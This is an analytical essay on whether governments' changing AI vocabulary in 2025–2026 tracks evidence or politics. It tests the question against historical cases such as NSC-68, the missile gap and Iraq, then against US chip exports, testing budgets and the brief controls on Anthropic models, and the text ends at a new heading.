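### Did wording follow evidence or elections?

The table sets out the six changes:

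| Where and when | Old wording | New wording | Stated reason | Change in the evidence | Change in politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, January 2025 | "Promise and peril" | "Global AI dominance" | Biden's rules held back innovation | More capable models; no sign of lower risk | Trump had just succeeded Biden |
| US, February 2025 | "AI safety" | "AI opportunity" | Too much caution would stifle a young industry | Little since January | Same new government |
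| US, June 2025 | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Security had become a pretext for regulation | None cited | Same new government |
| Britain, February 2025 | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | The name suits the work better | A report that risks may come from models themselves | Labour in office since July 2024; Trump newly returned |
| EU, 2021–2024 | "High-risk" uses | Adds models with "systemic risk" | Powerful general models could do widespread harm | ChatGPT and its successors | Same Commission president |
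| China, 2024–2025 | Loss of control as an extreme scenario | A principle and measures against it | Advances "beyond expectation" | Reasoning models and powerful free models | Same leadership |

Changes of government explain the tone of official language better than new evidence does. American and British officials moved away from the word "safety" in 2025, even as models became more capable. That same year, Chinese drafters looking at similar models wrote more about losing control of them. Because the evidence was similar, it can't by itself explain why the governments moved in opposite directions.

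America and Britain both dropped "safety" from the name of an institute after power had shifted to the right in America, from a Democratic president to a Republican one, and to the left in Britain, from the Conservatives to Labour. Competition for investment, or British deference to Washington, fits this pattern better than party ideology does.

Evidence seems to have had more influence on the details. Governments of every kind named biological weapons, and the European and Chinese drafters added categories after new kinds of models appeared. The Trump administration also changed course without an election, ordering classified tests of advanced models in June 2026 after Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do.

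Four cases are too few to prove much. If two of the four governments were going to soften their language anyway, and chance decided which two, there would be six possible pairs, so chance would pick the two that were newly elected one time in six. Even that assumes Britain's change from "safety" to "security" counts as softening, when "security" is arguably narrower rather than gentler. The three American changes add little evidence because they all followed one election.

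The sample is also biased, since it includes only governments that changed their wording. To estimate how often an election leads to new vocabulary, a researcher would need countries where a new government kept the old terms, and periods when alarming evidence appeared but officials kept the same wording. Those cases are harder to notice because governments don't announce that their wording has stayed the same.

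Trump had been in office for twenty months at the time of the September 2026 renaming, so a change of government doesn't explain it. The renaming followed a summer of alarming incidents, as we would expect if the new name reports a danger. But its tone resembles that of "dominance", a word Trump adopted in January 2025, before any of those incidents.

### Dull names and serious work

Governments have done some of their most serious work on AI risk under the least alarming names. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has neither "safety" nor "risk" in its name, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to test models for abilities relevant to biological and chemical weapons. The Trump administration wanted few rules for AI, so Lutnick's decision to keep those tests is better evidence of official concern than Biden's use of the word "peril".

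"Dual-use foundation model", "systemic risk" and the "covered frontier model" of Trump's June 2026 order are equally dry. Officials wrote each term to single out some models for tests or duties. Governments at Bletchley similarly used "frontier AI" to identify models that might cause a catastrophe.

An office's name, whether dull or frightening, doesn't prove that it is doing serious work. CAISI's instructions to test for weapons risks show what Lutnick wanted it to examine, but not whether officials acted on its findings. The best evidence that they did would be a case in which a bad result delayed an American product.

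## What do opened archives show about alarming and reassuring official language?

Nobody outside the Trump administration can yet read the papers behind its new name for AI. For older cases, historians and investigators have secret estimates, memoirs and recordings, so they can check leaders' statements against their beliefs, and those beliefs against the facts.

| Case | Did the official words match the belief? | Did the belief match the facts? |
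|---|---|---|
| NSC-68, 1950 | Stronger than the belief | Historians still disagree |
| American fears of a missile gap, 1957–61 | Mostly | No |
| Khrushchev's missile boasts, 1957–61 | No, he knew he had few | Yes |
| Iraq's weapons, 2002 | More certain than the belief | No |
| Coronavirus, 2020 | Calmer than the belief | Yes |

The five cases don't show how often officials mislead people. They are famous because the officials' words or beliefs were so wrong, and historians write less about fair warnings that come true. All five also concern weapons or a disease, so people could later count launchers, search for stockpiles or record deaths, but no such count could settle whether a technology deserves to be called "super".

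### NSC-68: exaggerating a danger that officials believed in

In 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb and the Communists won the civil war in China. On 31 January 1950 President Truman ordered a review of American strategy. A small team led by Paul Nitze, the State Department's chief planner, wrote the resulting report, the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950). *NSC 68* said that the Soviet Union "seeks to impose its absolute authority over the rest of the world" and that the outcome could decide the survival of "civilization itself". It recommended a rapid military build-up.

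Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, later explained the tone of NSC-68 in his memoirs, writing that its purpose was "to so bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" that the president could make a decision and officials would carry it out (quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*). Robert Lovett, a former under secretary of state, had advised the team to write in "Hemingway sentences". He added that if Americans could sell every useless article known to man, they should be able to sell "our very fine story".

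Nitze's team used NSC-68 to try to persuade other officials, including those who wanted to keep military spending down. Voters couldn't read the paper, which was top secret until the government declassified it on 27 February 1975, according to Air Force Magazine's *NSC-68* (2004). So Acheson wasn't admitting that he deceived the public, though his phrase is easy to misread that way. A secret paper can be an attempt to persuade, although historians often treat such papers as the record of what a government really thought.

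Acheson and Nitze seem to have believed in the danger. According to the chapter "NSC-68" in the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze thought the prospect of war was "considerably greater" than it had been the previous autumn. Northern Virginia Community College's *Notes on NSC-68* include a historian's judgement that NSC-68 reflected Acheson's "fundamental thinking". General Omar Bradley, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called Acheson an "uncompromising hawk".

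They also had a political reason to sound tough. In January 1950 a jury convicted Alger Hiss of perjury. Hiss was a former State Department official who had been accused of spying for the Soviet Union. In February Senator Joseph McCarthy began claiming that the department was full of Communists. A hard line on Moscow helped answer such charges, but Acheson could want that protection and still fear the Soviet Union.

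Acheson spent the early months of 1950 giving speeches about the Soviet challenge. He admitted in his memoirs that he and his colleagues may have made their points "clearer than truth", and he defended this as what most educators do. He thought a busy audience would not follow a carefully qualified argument.

Officials who read the paper could see some of the exaggeration. It estimated that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, but gave no figure for the cost of its proposed build-up. Charles Bohlen and George Kennan, two of the State Department's leading experts on the Soviet Union, thought it overstated the Soviet desire for conquest. People outside the government could see only that the speeches were alarming and the defence budget was still small. Truman accepted a large increase only after North Korea invaded South Korea in June, and military spending then more than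 tripled.

### The missile gap: sincere and wrong

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready by the end of 1962, or by the end of 1961 with a crash programme. The United States expected to have 65 by 1961. Politicians and journalists called the difference the missile gap.

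Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* collects the declassified estimates and two histories of the affair. In one, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the number 500 to an earlier mistake about bombers. In July 1955, American attachés in Moscow counted 28 of the new Bison bombers at an air show. Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed, that the factory made them in batches of ten, and that production would soon speed up. Their forecasts rose to 500 or more. The analysts found the figure easy to believe because it was roughly what they thought the Soviet Union would need to attack America.

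Economists at the CIA then studied the numbers on the bombers' tails. They found aircraft numbered 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none numbered 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was apparently making batches of five, so production was about half what the Air Force supposed. When the bomber forecast collapsed, Air Force analysts essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500, according to Kaplan.

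In February 1960 the agencies issued a lower forecast, from which the Air Force partly dissented. A CIA history reprinted by Bird and Bird compares it with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have:

| Middle of | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |

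The forecasts of Soviet missile strength followed the forecasters' interests. By August 1960 the Air Force expected 700 Soviet launchers in mid-1963, the CIA 400, and the Army and Navy 200. A large Soviet force was an argument for more American bombers and missiles, which the Air Force would operate. The Army and Navy were competing with the Air Force for money, so they had reason to guess low, but even their forecast was more than twice the true figure. That is good evidence that the fear was mostly sincere. Nobody had reliable information, so analysts filled the gaps with what they already believed about Soviet aims.

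The evidence against the forecast was mostly an absence of missile tests, which was hard to interpret. By the summer of 1958, American radar had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made America's Atlas missile, pointed out that a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready. He concluded that the CIA had missed some, and took this theory to Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat with presidential ambitions. CIA officials looked for the extra tests, found none, and slowly concluded that the forecast was wrong.

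Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a Soviet force of 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers to build. Nobody had seen construction on that scale. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, replied that the Soviets were hiding their missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

President Eisenhower publicly denied that there was a missile gap. He had asked an aide to find out what had happened to the missing bombers, and he had secret photographs from the U-2, a spy plane that flew over the Soviet Union. He couldn't mention the U-2 to Symington, so to his critics he seemed a complacent old general with no evidence. They had some reason to be suspicious. In January 1960 his defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no gap, although the previous secretary had said a year earlier that the Soviets could soon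 have three times as many missiles. Gates explained that analysts were now estimating what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build, which looked to the senators like a convenient change of method.

John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a declassified memoir by an official who worked on the question, describes press reports of hundreds of Soviet launchers. Declassified estimates cast doubt on Air & Space Forces Magazine's argument that Kennedy knew the truth all along because Eisenhower had the CIA, Strategic Air Command and the Joint Chiefs brief him. Kennedy could have learned that the Soviets had only about ten missiles in place, but the CIA was still predicting hundreds within three years, and Strategic Air Command was the most alarmed.

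A new spy satellite, Corona, settled the argument. Its first successful flight, in August 1960, brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. In a memorandum of 6 September 1961, later published by the State Department, officials warned that the current figure of 50 to 100 launchers was "probably too high". Two weeks later the agencies cut it to between 10 and 25. In a footnote to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), the Air Force's intelligence chief still put the mid-year number at about 50. The columnist Joseph Alsop, who had loudly warned of the gap, reported the new figures within days. The photographs stayed secret until President Clinton ordered their release in 1995, according to the CIA's history of the programme.

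Before 1961, a newspaper reader could hardly have worked out how many missiles the Soviet Union had. But a careful reader might have noticed that the people who gave the highest estimates often wanted to buy or sell missiles, and that none of them could point to a Soviet launch site.

### Khrushchev: bluffing about his own strength

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, tried to keep fear of Soviet missiles alive. In November 1957 he told American reporter Henry Shapiro that the missiles "cannot be stopped" and proposed a "peaceful rocket contest just like a rifle-shooting match", as Time's *Russia* reported. On 5 February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised the "mass production" of ICBMs and insisted that this was not just rhetoric. He also said it was turning out missiles "like sausages". Two CIA papers in 1959 accepted mass production as fact, according to Bird and Bird's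 history. More than two years after Khrushchev's announcement, the Soviet Union had four launchers.

Nikita Khrushchev's son Sergei, a missile engineer, writes in American Heritage that his father privately decided on "bluff and intimidation" to deter a Western attack (Khrushchev, 1999). On a visit to England in April 1956, Nikita Khrushchev asked his hosts whether they knew how many nuclear warheads it would take to wipe out their island, told them the number, and cheerfully added that he had plenty. At the time, Soviet factories were making only one type of nuclear missile, and the United States was nearly eleven times stronger in nuclear weapons.

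A year earlier Eisenhower had proposed "Open Skies", which would have let each side fly over the other's territory to check for signs of a surprise attack. Khrushchev refused. His son says Khrushchev feared the flights would reveal "how much weaker we were than they" and tempt the Americans to attack first. Boasting about missiles also cost less than building them, and Khrushchev wanted to spend money on housing and farms instead of matching the American forces.

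Khrushchev's son may have wanted to show his father as a man of peace who bluffed to avoid fighting, but Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, said much the same in 1961, while Khrushchev was still in power. Penkovskiy called the missile gap a hoax and said the ICBM force was practically non-existent. The satellite pictures supported him. In his memoirs, excerpted in Time's *Special Section*, Khrushchev recalled worrying that an enemy could destroy his first ICBM on its launching pad because it was so easy to see from the air.

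Khrushchev's boast was partly true. The State Department volume shows that in September 1961 American agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe. His claim to great striking power was based on a real force, but he misled people about which continent it could hit.

Khrushchev claimed in 1957 to have "outstripped" the United States in developing ICBMs, but when he described what could reach America he added "submarine missiles and other means which now exist". The CIA (1960) took this to mean that he didn't think the ICBMs were enough by themselves. A leader who expects experts to study his words may avoid claims they could prove false, so his exact wording can be more informative than his tone.

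His refusal of inspections was a weaker clue. A country might refuse them to hide either great strength or weakness, and Stalin's successors were secretive about almost everything. Comparing Soviet statements with Soviet weapons worked better. *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush, 1965) contrasted what Soviet leaders had threatened to do with what they could have done, decades before any Soviet archive opened. *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981* (Mihalka) likewise argued that analysts should compare public claims about Soviet forces with the forces deployed.

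The bluff eventually backfired. Khrushchev wanted security without an expensive arms race, but the Americans responded to Sputnik and his boasts by starting or speeding up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. By 1961 the United States was well ahead.

### Iraq: dropping the caveats

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies produced a secret National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons for officials and members of Congress. On 4 October they published a white paper on the same subject for the public, and a week later Congress voted to authorise war. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two documents in a July 2004 report and concluded that the white paper had misrepresented the agencies' judgements by leaving out their caveats.

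| Subject | Secret estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Banned weapons programmes | "We judge" that Iraq has continued them | Iraq has continued them |
| Chemical weapons stockpile | A probable size, after a warning that the agencies had "little specific information" | A probable size, without the warning |
| Aluminium tubes, possibly for enriching uranium | The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau disagree | "Some" specialists disagree |
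| Drones | Air Force intelligence doubts that they are mainly for spreading germs or chemicals | No mention of the doubt |

None of the changes looks like a lie on its own. A reader who sees "we judge" knows that an analyst has weighed evidence and might be wrong. Without those words, the claim sounds like something a spy has seen. The word "some" also hides who the doubters were. The Energy Department employed the government's experts on uranium enrichment, so its view of the tubes deserved more weight than a count of agencies would suggest.

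Political leaders went further than either document. Vice President Dick Cheney said on 26 August, before the estimate existed, that there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. On 7 October President George W. Bush warned that the final proof could come "in the form of a mushroom cloud". The agencies judged that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it, though the State Department's analysts did not accept that judgement.

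The Senate committee returned to these speeches in 2008 and found that intelligence generally supported what leaders had said about Iraq's weapons, though they had failed to mention disagreements in that intelligence. It found no intelligence to support their suggestions that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners. Most of the committee's Republicans voted against the report, so its judgement of the administration's honesty is more open to dispute than its comparison of the speeches with the intelligence.

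The secret estimate was also wrong. Inspectors who searched Iraq after the invasion found no stockpiles, and the committee concluded in 2004 that the evidence had not justified most of the estimate's main judgements. Restoring the caveats would have made the public account more honest, but the belief it described would still have been mistaken.

The invasion also shows the limits of judging a warning by how much a government does in response. Bush sent troops to Iraq with chemical protection suits, which is hard to explain if commanders thought Iraq had no chemical weapons. These preparations show that the fear was real, but the fear had no bearing on whether the weapons existed.

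Some warning signs were public before the vote. The white paper mentioned that specialists disagreed about the tubes. The CIA also released a letter saying that Iraq seemed, for the time being, to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States, which fitted poorly with the president's urgency. The secret estimate's main conclusions, with the caveats missing from the white paper, came out only in July 2003, after the invasion.

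### Coronavirus: hiding alarm

In early 2020 President Trump made the new coronavirus sound less serious than he knew it to be, whereas leaders in the other cases made something sound bigger or more certain than they knew it to be. On 7 February he told the journalist Bob Woodward by telephone that the virus travelled through the air and was deadlier than even a "strenuous" flu. "This is deadly stuff," he said. Woodward recorded the call and released the recording in September 2020, when he published his book *Rage*.

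Trump was telling the public something very different. On 26 February he said the country's 15 cases would be "down to close to zero" within a couple of days. The next day he said the virus would one day disappear "like a miracle". On 19 March he told Woodward, "I wanted to always play it down," explaining that he didn't want to create a panic.

The February call is better evidence than the March recording because it came before the reassurances. By 19 March Trump had declared a national emergency, and a president who has been caught out has a reason to say he knew all along. Even in February, though, he was talking to an author who planned to quote him, so he may have wanted to seem well informed. He may also have become less worried over the following three weeks. The safest conclusion is that he had heard and could repeat a frightening description of the virus, and chose not to give it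 to the public.

A leader can have good reasons to stay calm in an emergency, because people who panic may empty the shops or crowd the hospitals. Trump also faced an election in November and often treated the stock market as a measure of his success. The recordings don't show which of these mattered most to him.

The government's actions gave a better idea of the danger than Trump's speeches did. On 31 January 2020 it declared a public health emergency and barred most foreigners who had recently been in China. On 24 February the White House asked Congress for $2.5 billion to fight the coronavirus. The next day Nancy Messonnier, a senior official at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told reporters that the virus would spread in American communities and that only the timing was in question. The travel ban was ambiguous evidence, since Trump liked to restrict immigration anyway.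 He had no such reason to want an emergency budget if he believed the disease was about to vanish.

The cheerful tone of Trump's order on Super Intelligence and his promises of "limitless opportunities" from AI don't show whether he fears it. Six years earlier, he sounded calm about the virus and praised the country's prospects in public after describing the threat as deadly on the telephone. But a president who saw no danger would say the same things. Eisenhower sounded calm about Soviet missiles because he had seen reassuring evidence, and listeners could not have told from tone alone that his calm had a different basis from Trump's.

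## Which signs separate assessment from positioning, and what do they show for 2026?

Tone is a poor guide to whether a government believes its official statements about AI. Seven questions are more helpful, and most of them can be asked without a security clearance. An answer counts as evidence only if it is more common among governments that are reporting a danger than among governments that are choosing words for effect. The answers don't show whether a statement is true. The Air Force analysts who believed in the missile gap were wrong, even though they named a weapon, a number and a date.

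### Does the new word pick out different things?

Officials who learn that some AI systems are dangerous need a way to refer to only those systems. If a new term covers only part of what the old one covered, someone has probably distinguished between the systems. Trump's order uses the existing legal definition of "artificial intelligence" for "Super Intelligence", so the two terms cover exactly the same systems.

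The same administration did distinguish between kinds of AI when it had a practical reason to. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of advanced computing power in data centres abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes an exception for computing used only to run certain commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. Officials evidently worried less about these systems than about a rival's other AI. The official name, "Super Intelligence", can't express that distinction because it covers recommender systems too.

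A term can be narrow for reasons other than danger. A company that calls only its most expensive model "Ultra" is sorting its products by price. A government could protect its own industry by defining "dangerous AI" so that the term fits only foreign models. Frightened officials may still settle for a broad term because their lawyers don't want to rewrite dozens of statutes.

### Does the statement name a harm, a mechanism, a time and a confidence level?

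An official who gives details takes a risk, because other people can check them. Here is an invented example that contains all four:

"Within two years, criminals will probably black out a large city by using AI models to find flaws in the software that controls its power grid. We have moderate confidence in this judgement."

Engineers who read this assessment know which software to inspect, and after two years everyone will know whether the blackout happened. A critic can also ask why the confidence is only moderate. Readers can't check "AI is a grave threat" in these ways because it doesn't specify a system, an event, a deadline or a level of confidence.

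Trump named none of the four in his renaming order. He came closer in June, in Executive Order 14409. He wrote that America refused to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", but he also ordered tests of models' cyber abilities, which at least shows what kind of harm officials had in mind.

Details can make a false claim more persuasive, as they did in the American estimate of Iraq's weapons. A speaker who invents a date faces no consequences until it arrives, and may have left office by then. Vagueness can be honest when an exact statement would expose a spy or show hackers where to look.

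### Do different audiences hear the same thing?

Someone reporting an assessment may simplify it for the public but should describe roughly the same level of danger to every audience. If they describe a greater danger to people who might make concessions than to investors, they are probably changing what they say to suit the listener.

American officials discussed AI's dangers more openly with insiders than with the public. Hindustan Times reports that on 29 September Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch at the White House to discuss the risks of AI. Hours later he signed an order that mentioned no risks. In June, Executive Order 14409 had told officials to build a secret testing process, but the White House's public fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called Trump "the most forward leaning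 President on innovation in American history" and promised continued American dominance.

This pattern suggests that the public wording was positioning and that some officials were more worried than it implied, as Trump had been about the coronavirus.

However, different audiences sometimes need different information. A doctor can truthfully give a colleague more alarming detail than she gives a nervous patient. Even a perfectly consistent message can be poor evidence of an assessment if everyone is repeating an instruction. Kratsios told foreign governments much the same thing in 2025 and 2026, using two different names for the technology, and this shows a settled policy rather than a settled view of the danger.

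### Does the timing follow evidence or the political calendar?

If officials change their wording soon after a test, discovery or accident, and no election, summit or party conference is near, they were probably responding to evidence.

The two lists overlap in September 2026. Trump began looking for a new name two months after the attack on Hugging Face became public, but also about six weeks before an election and a few days before Xi's visit. The Bloomberg report in The Straits Times describes the new name as part of an attempt to repair the technology's public image, and says that voters had made their dislike clear in the midterms. That may be right, but the dates can't confirm it because they fit the other explanations too.

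In 2026, the timing of an announcement is weak evidence of whether a government is assessing a danger or taking a political position, because AI companies disclosed so many incidents that almost any announcement would have followed one. Officials also hold decisions for a summit or a speech, so a change that looks political may rest on evidence they received months before.

### Did analysts or communicators write it?

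Knowing who chose the wording helps a reader guess its purpose, because intelligence analysts have to separate evidence from assumption and record disagreement, while speechwriters have to keep an audience's attention.

No analyst is known to have helped choose the name "Super Intelligence". Trump tested names on his followers and explained his choice to reporters. In Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, he compares "artificial intelligence" to "fake news" and adds that he will now call the media "artificial news". He objected to the word "artificial" and what it suggests. He also chose the name first and then gave Kratsios 60 days to propose what it should mean, whereas an analyst would normally decide which systems she was worried about before looking for a name.

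Experts also choose words to win people over. IBTimes UK traces the term "artificial intelligence" to a proposal dated 31 August 1955 by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon for a summer research project at Dartmouth College. Researchers write proposals to win support, so the older name may have begun partly as a sales pitch too. The planners who wrote NSC-68 admitted that they meant to bludgeon their readers. Conversely, a press officer can summarise an assessment faithfully if her superiors allow it.

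### Does the government accept costs that fit the claim?

Governments give up money, speed or votes for things they believe in, but the sacrifice has to match the belief.

What counts as a matching cost depends on what officials are afraid of. Some may fear the machine itself, because it could escape human control. Others may fear what a hostile country would do with it. The two groups would want different policies:

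| Policy | Fears the machine itself | Fears a rival's AI | Has no great fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling advanced chips to China | Refuses, and limits computing power at home too | Withholds the best chips, and perhaps sells older ones | Sells whatever earns money |
| Testing models | Pays for extensive tests, including tests of control | Tests for abilities an enemy could use, mostly in secret | Does little |
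| Compulsory licences | Wants them | Refuses them if they would slow American firms | Refuses them |
| Military use | Waits until the controls are reliable | Adopts AI fast and guards it from theft | Adopts whatever is useful |
| Overall pace | Slows down | Races | Races |

As the last row shows, Trump's refusal to slow down makes it less likely that he mainly fears AI itself, but it fits both fear of a rival and a lack of fear. The sale of chips to China looks like a decision that would help tell those two apart.

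### Nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese companies

AI developers train and run their models on specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia makes the best ones. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip in China and that the government would take 25% of the sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). The following month the Commerce Department stopped refusing such exports by default and began judging each application separately.

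Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the department's conditions. A company could send China no more than half as many chips as it sold to American customers for use in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers. The H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the government never approved sales of the newer Blackwell chips.

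The US still approved a large number of chips for sale to companies with Chinese ties. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports figures that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 Nvidia H200s and similar AMD chips for these companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that the two manufacturers had asked to sell. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. The approved chips may not all have been sold, and Nvidia called its shipments limited, but it sold China $2.4 billion of this generation of chips in the three months to 25 October.

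These approvals are hard to reconcile with the view that fear of China explains American policy. Democratic senators objected that the chips could strengthen China's military and help it carry out cyberattacks on the United States, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*. Clayton and other officials cite much the same dangers, including AI attacks on power stations, when they argue that America must win the race, yet the government has licensed the chips for sale to China.

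Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, answered that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The argument is that Chinese companies have less reason to pay for the development of Chinese chips if they can buy American ones. Beijing's behaviour gives this some support. Chinese officials restricted imports of the H200 to encourage companies to use domestic processors, and about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. If Beijing thinks the chips would hold back its own industry, an official in Washington could reasonably think so too. A government moderately worried about China might therefore sell them, and so might one that only wanted its 25%. A government very frightened of losing its lead would be less likely to take the risk.

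The November rules on renting computing power look more like a response to fear. Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but apparently they could rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how the Commerce Department dropped a Biden-era rule on AI chips and did not replace it for about a year and a half. In November the department began to require licences for chips bound for any data centre that rents more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later uses them that way.

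Not all officials wanted the restrictions. The Commerce Department announced that the rules were "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual phrase as a sign that the agencies were split. Treasury Secretary Bessent had publicly complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the government is investigating for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China. The rules also came soon after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his job in a scandal connected with Megaspeed. Chinese companies had been renting the chips for years, so some of the urgency may have come from the scandal.

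None of this suggests fear of superintelligence itself. Someone who expected it to escape human control would worry as much about chips in Texas as about chips in Shanghai, and selling older chips to China adds to the world's total computing power.

### A testing office with a new name and the old budget

The government had already renamed its civilian office for testing AI models from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By early November it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year.

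FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* notes that the centre had received the same sum in each of the two previous years. Kratsios told a House committee in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", because people who can test advanced models earn much more in industry. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, said it needed closer to $100 million. His bill to give the centre a basis in law would provide $20 million.

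ABC News puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes a government loan in the American total, bringing it to about $15 million, and says that AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The two budget comparisons are roughly consistent, since both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

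We would expect a government to expand such an office if it were frightened and neglect it if it were not. But the flat budget is poor evidence of what the president wanted, because Congress sets it. His staff had more control over who ran the centre. According to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, the White House asked a new director to resign in April, within days of his arrival. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, where he had worked. His successor left after a few months. Leaving the post without a permanent holder during a summer of AI break-ins seems inconsistent with great alarm.

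The ban on publishing is more ambiguous. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop releasing its assessments while agencies put Executive Order 14409 into effect. Cairncross and Bessent had been arguing that security should carry more weight in model testing. They may have stopped the civilian testers from publishing because they took the dangers seriously and wanted the work done in secret. The NSA's spending on tests is also secret, so the public budget understates the total effort. But the ban might also have suited White House advisers such as David Sacks, who had warned that overzealous testing would slow the release of new models.

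### A licence that lasted eighteen days

Trump's government rejected compulsory licences for AI models throughout the year, and Executive Order 14409 ruled them out. When Trump signed the renaming order, Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) describes preventing excessive rules as part of the Super Intelligence Force's job. Officials would take this position whether they feared losing to China or had no fears at all.

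The government's actions in June are much more informative. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company switched both models off. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first major case in which the United States used export control law directly against AI models instead of chips. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick confirmed in a letter that exporting the models no longer required a licence. The administration had opposed licensing, yet for eighteen days it in effect imposed it on two of the most advanced products in the country.

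The act had a downside, since every week offline gave competitors time to catch up. It also targeted particular systems. The terms on which Lutnick ended the controls give some idea of what officials feared. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on releasing future models, and report malicious activity. Officials worried about hackers and hostile states would ask for these commitments.

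Resentment of Anthropic could explain the export controls on its models, but not why officials also held back its main competitor, OpenAI. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, wrote that the government had never explained the controls to the company. But CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave it only to a small group of vetted partners.

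A second, more serious difficulty is that the government's own testers had little influence on the decision to block Anthropic's models, according to Transformer. They appear to have tested the model days before it went offline, and their chief reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. The outcome then depended on a struggle among Sacks, Bessent, Wiles, Lutnick and several business leaders. Acts that require sacrifice are usually good evidence of belief, and this one shows that some powerful people were worried, but not that they had read an assessment and followed it.

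### Why military adoption reveals so little

Military spending on AI shows that officials think it is powerful, but not whether they think it is dangerous, because armies buy some things for the harm they can do, such as explosives, and others because they are useful, such as lorries. Trump's June memorandum on military AI is ambiguous for the same reason.

Refusing to use an AI system would be stronger evidence of real concern. If commanders wanted a system for choosing targets and could afford it, but left it unused because they didn't trust it, they would be giving up military strength, which an army without such worries would be unlikely to do.

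The best-known dispute of the year suggests positioning. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models to control autonomous weapons, and Hegseth punished the company for it. An official worried about uncontrollable machines might have welcomed that restriction. But Hegseth may have agreed that such weapons were dangerous and objected only to a private company making the decision. Bessent's statement in November that SI should not act autonomously in major military actions is more useful evidence than his use of the term "SI", because if the Pentagon fields a weapon that does so, everyone will be able to see that the government has broken its commitment.

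### Do rivals, allies and opponents agree?

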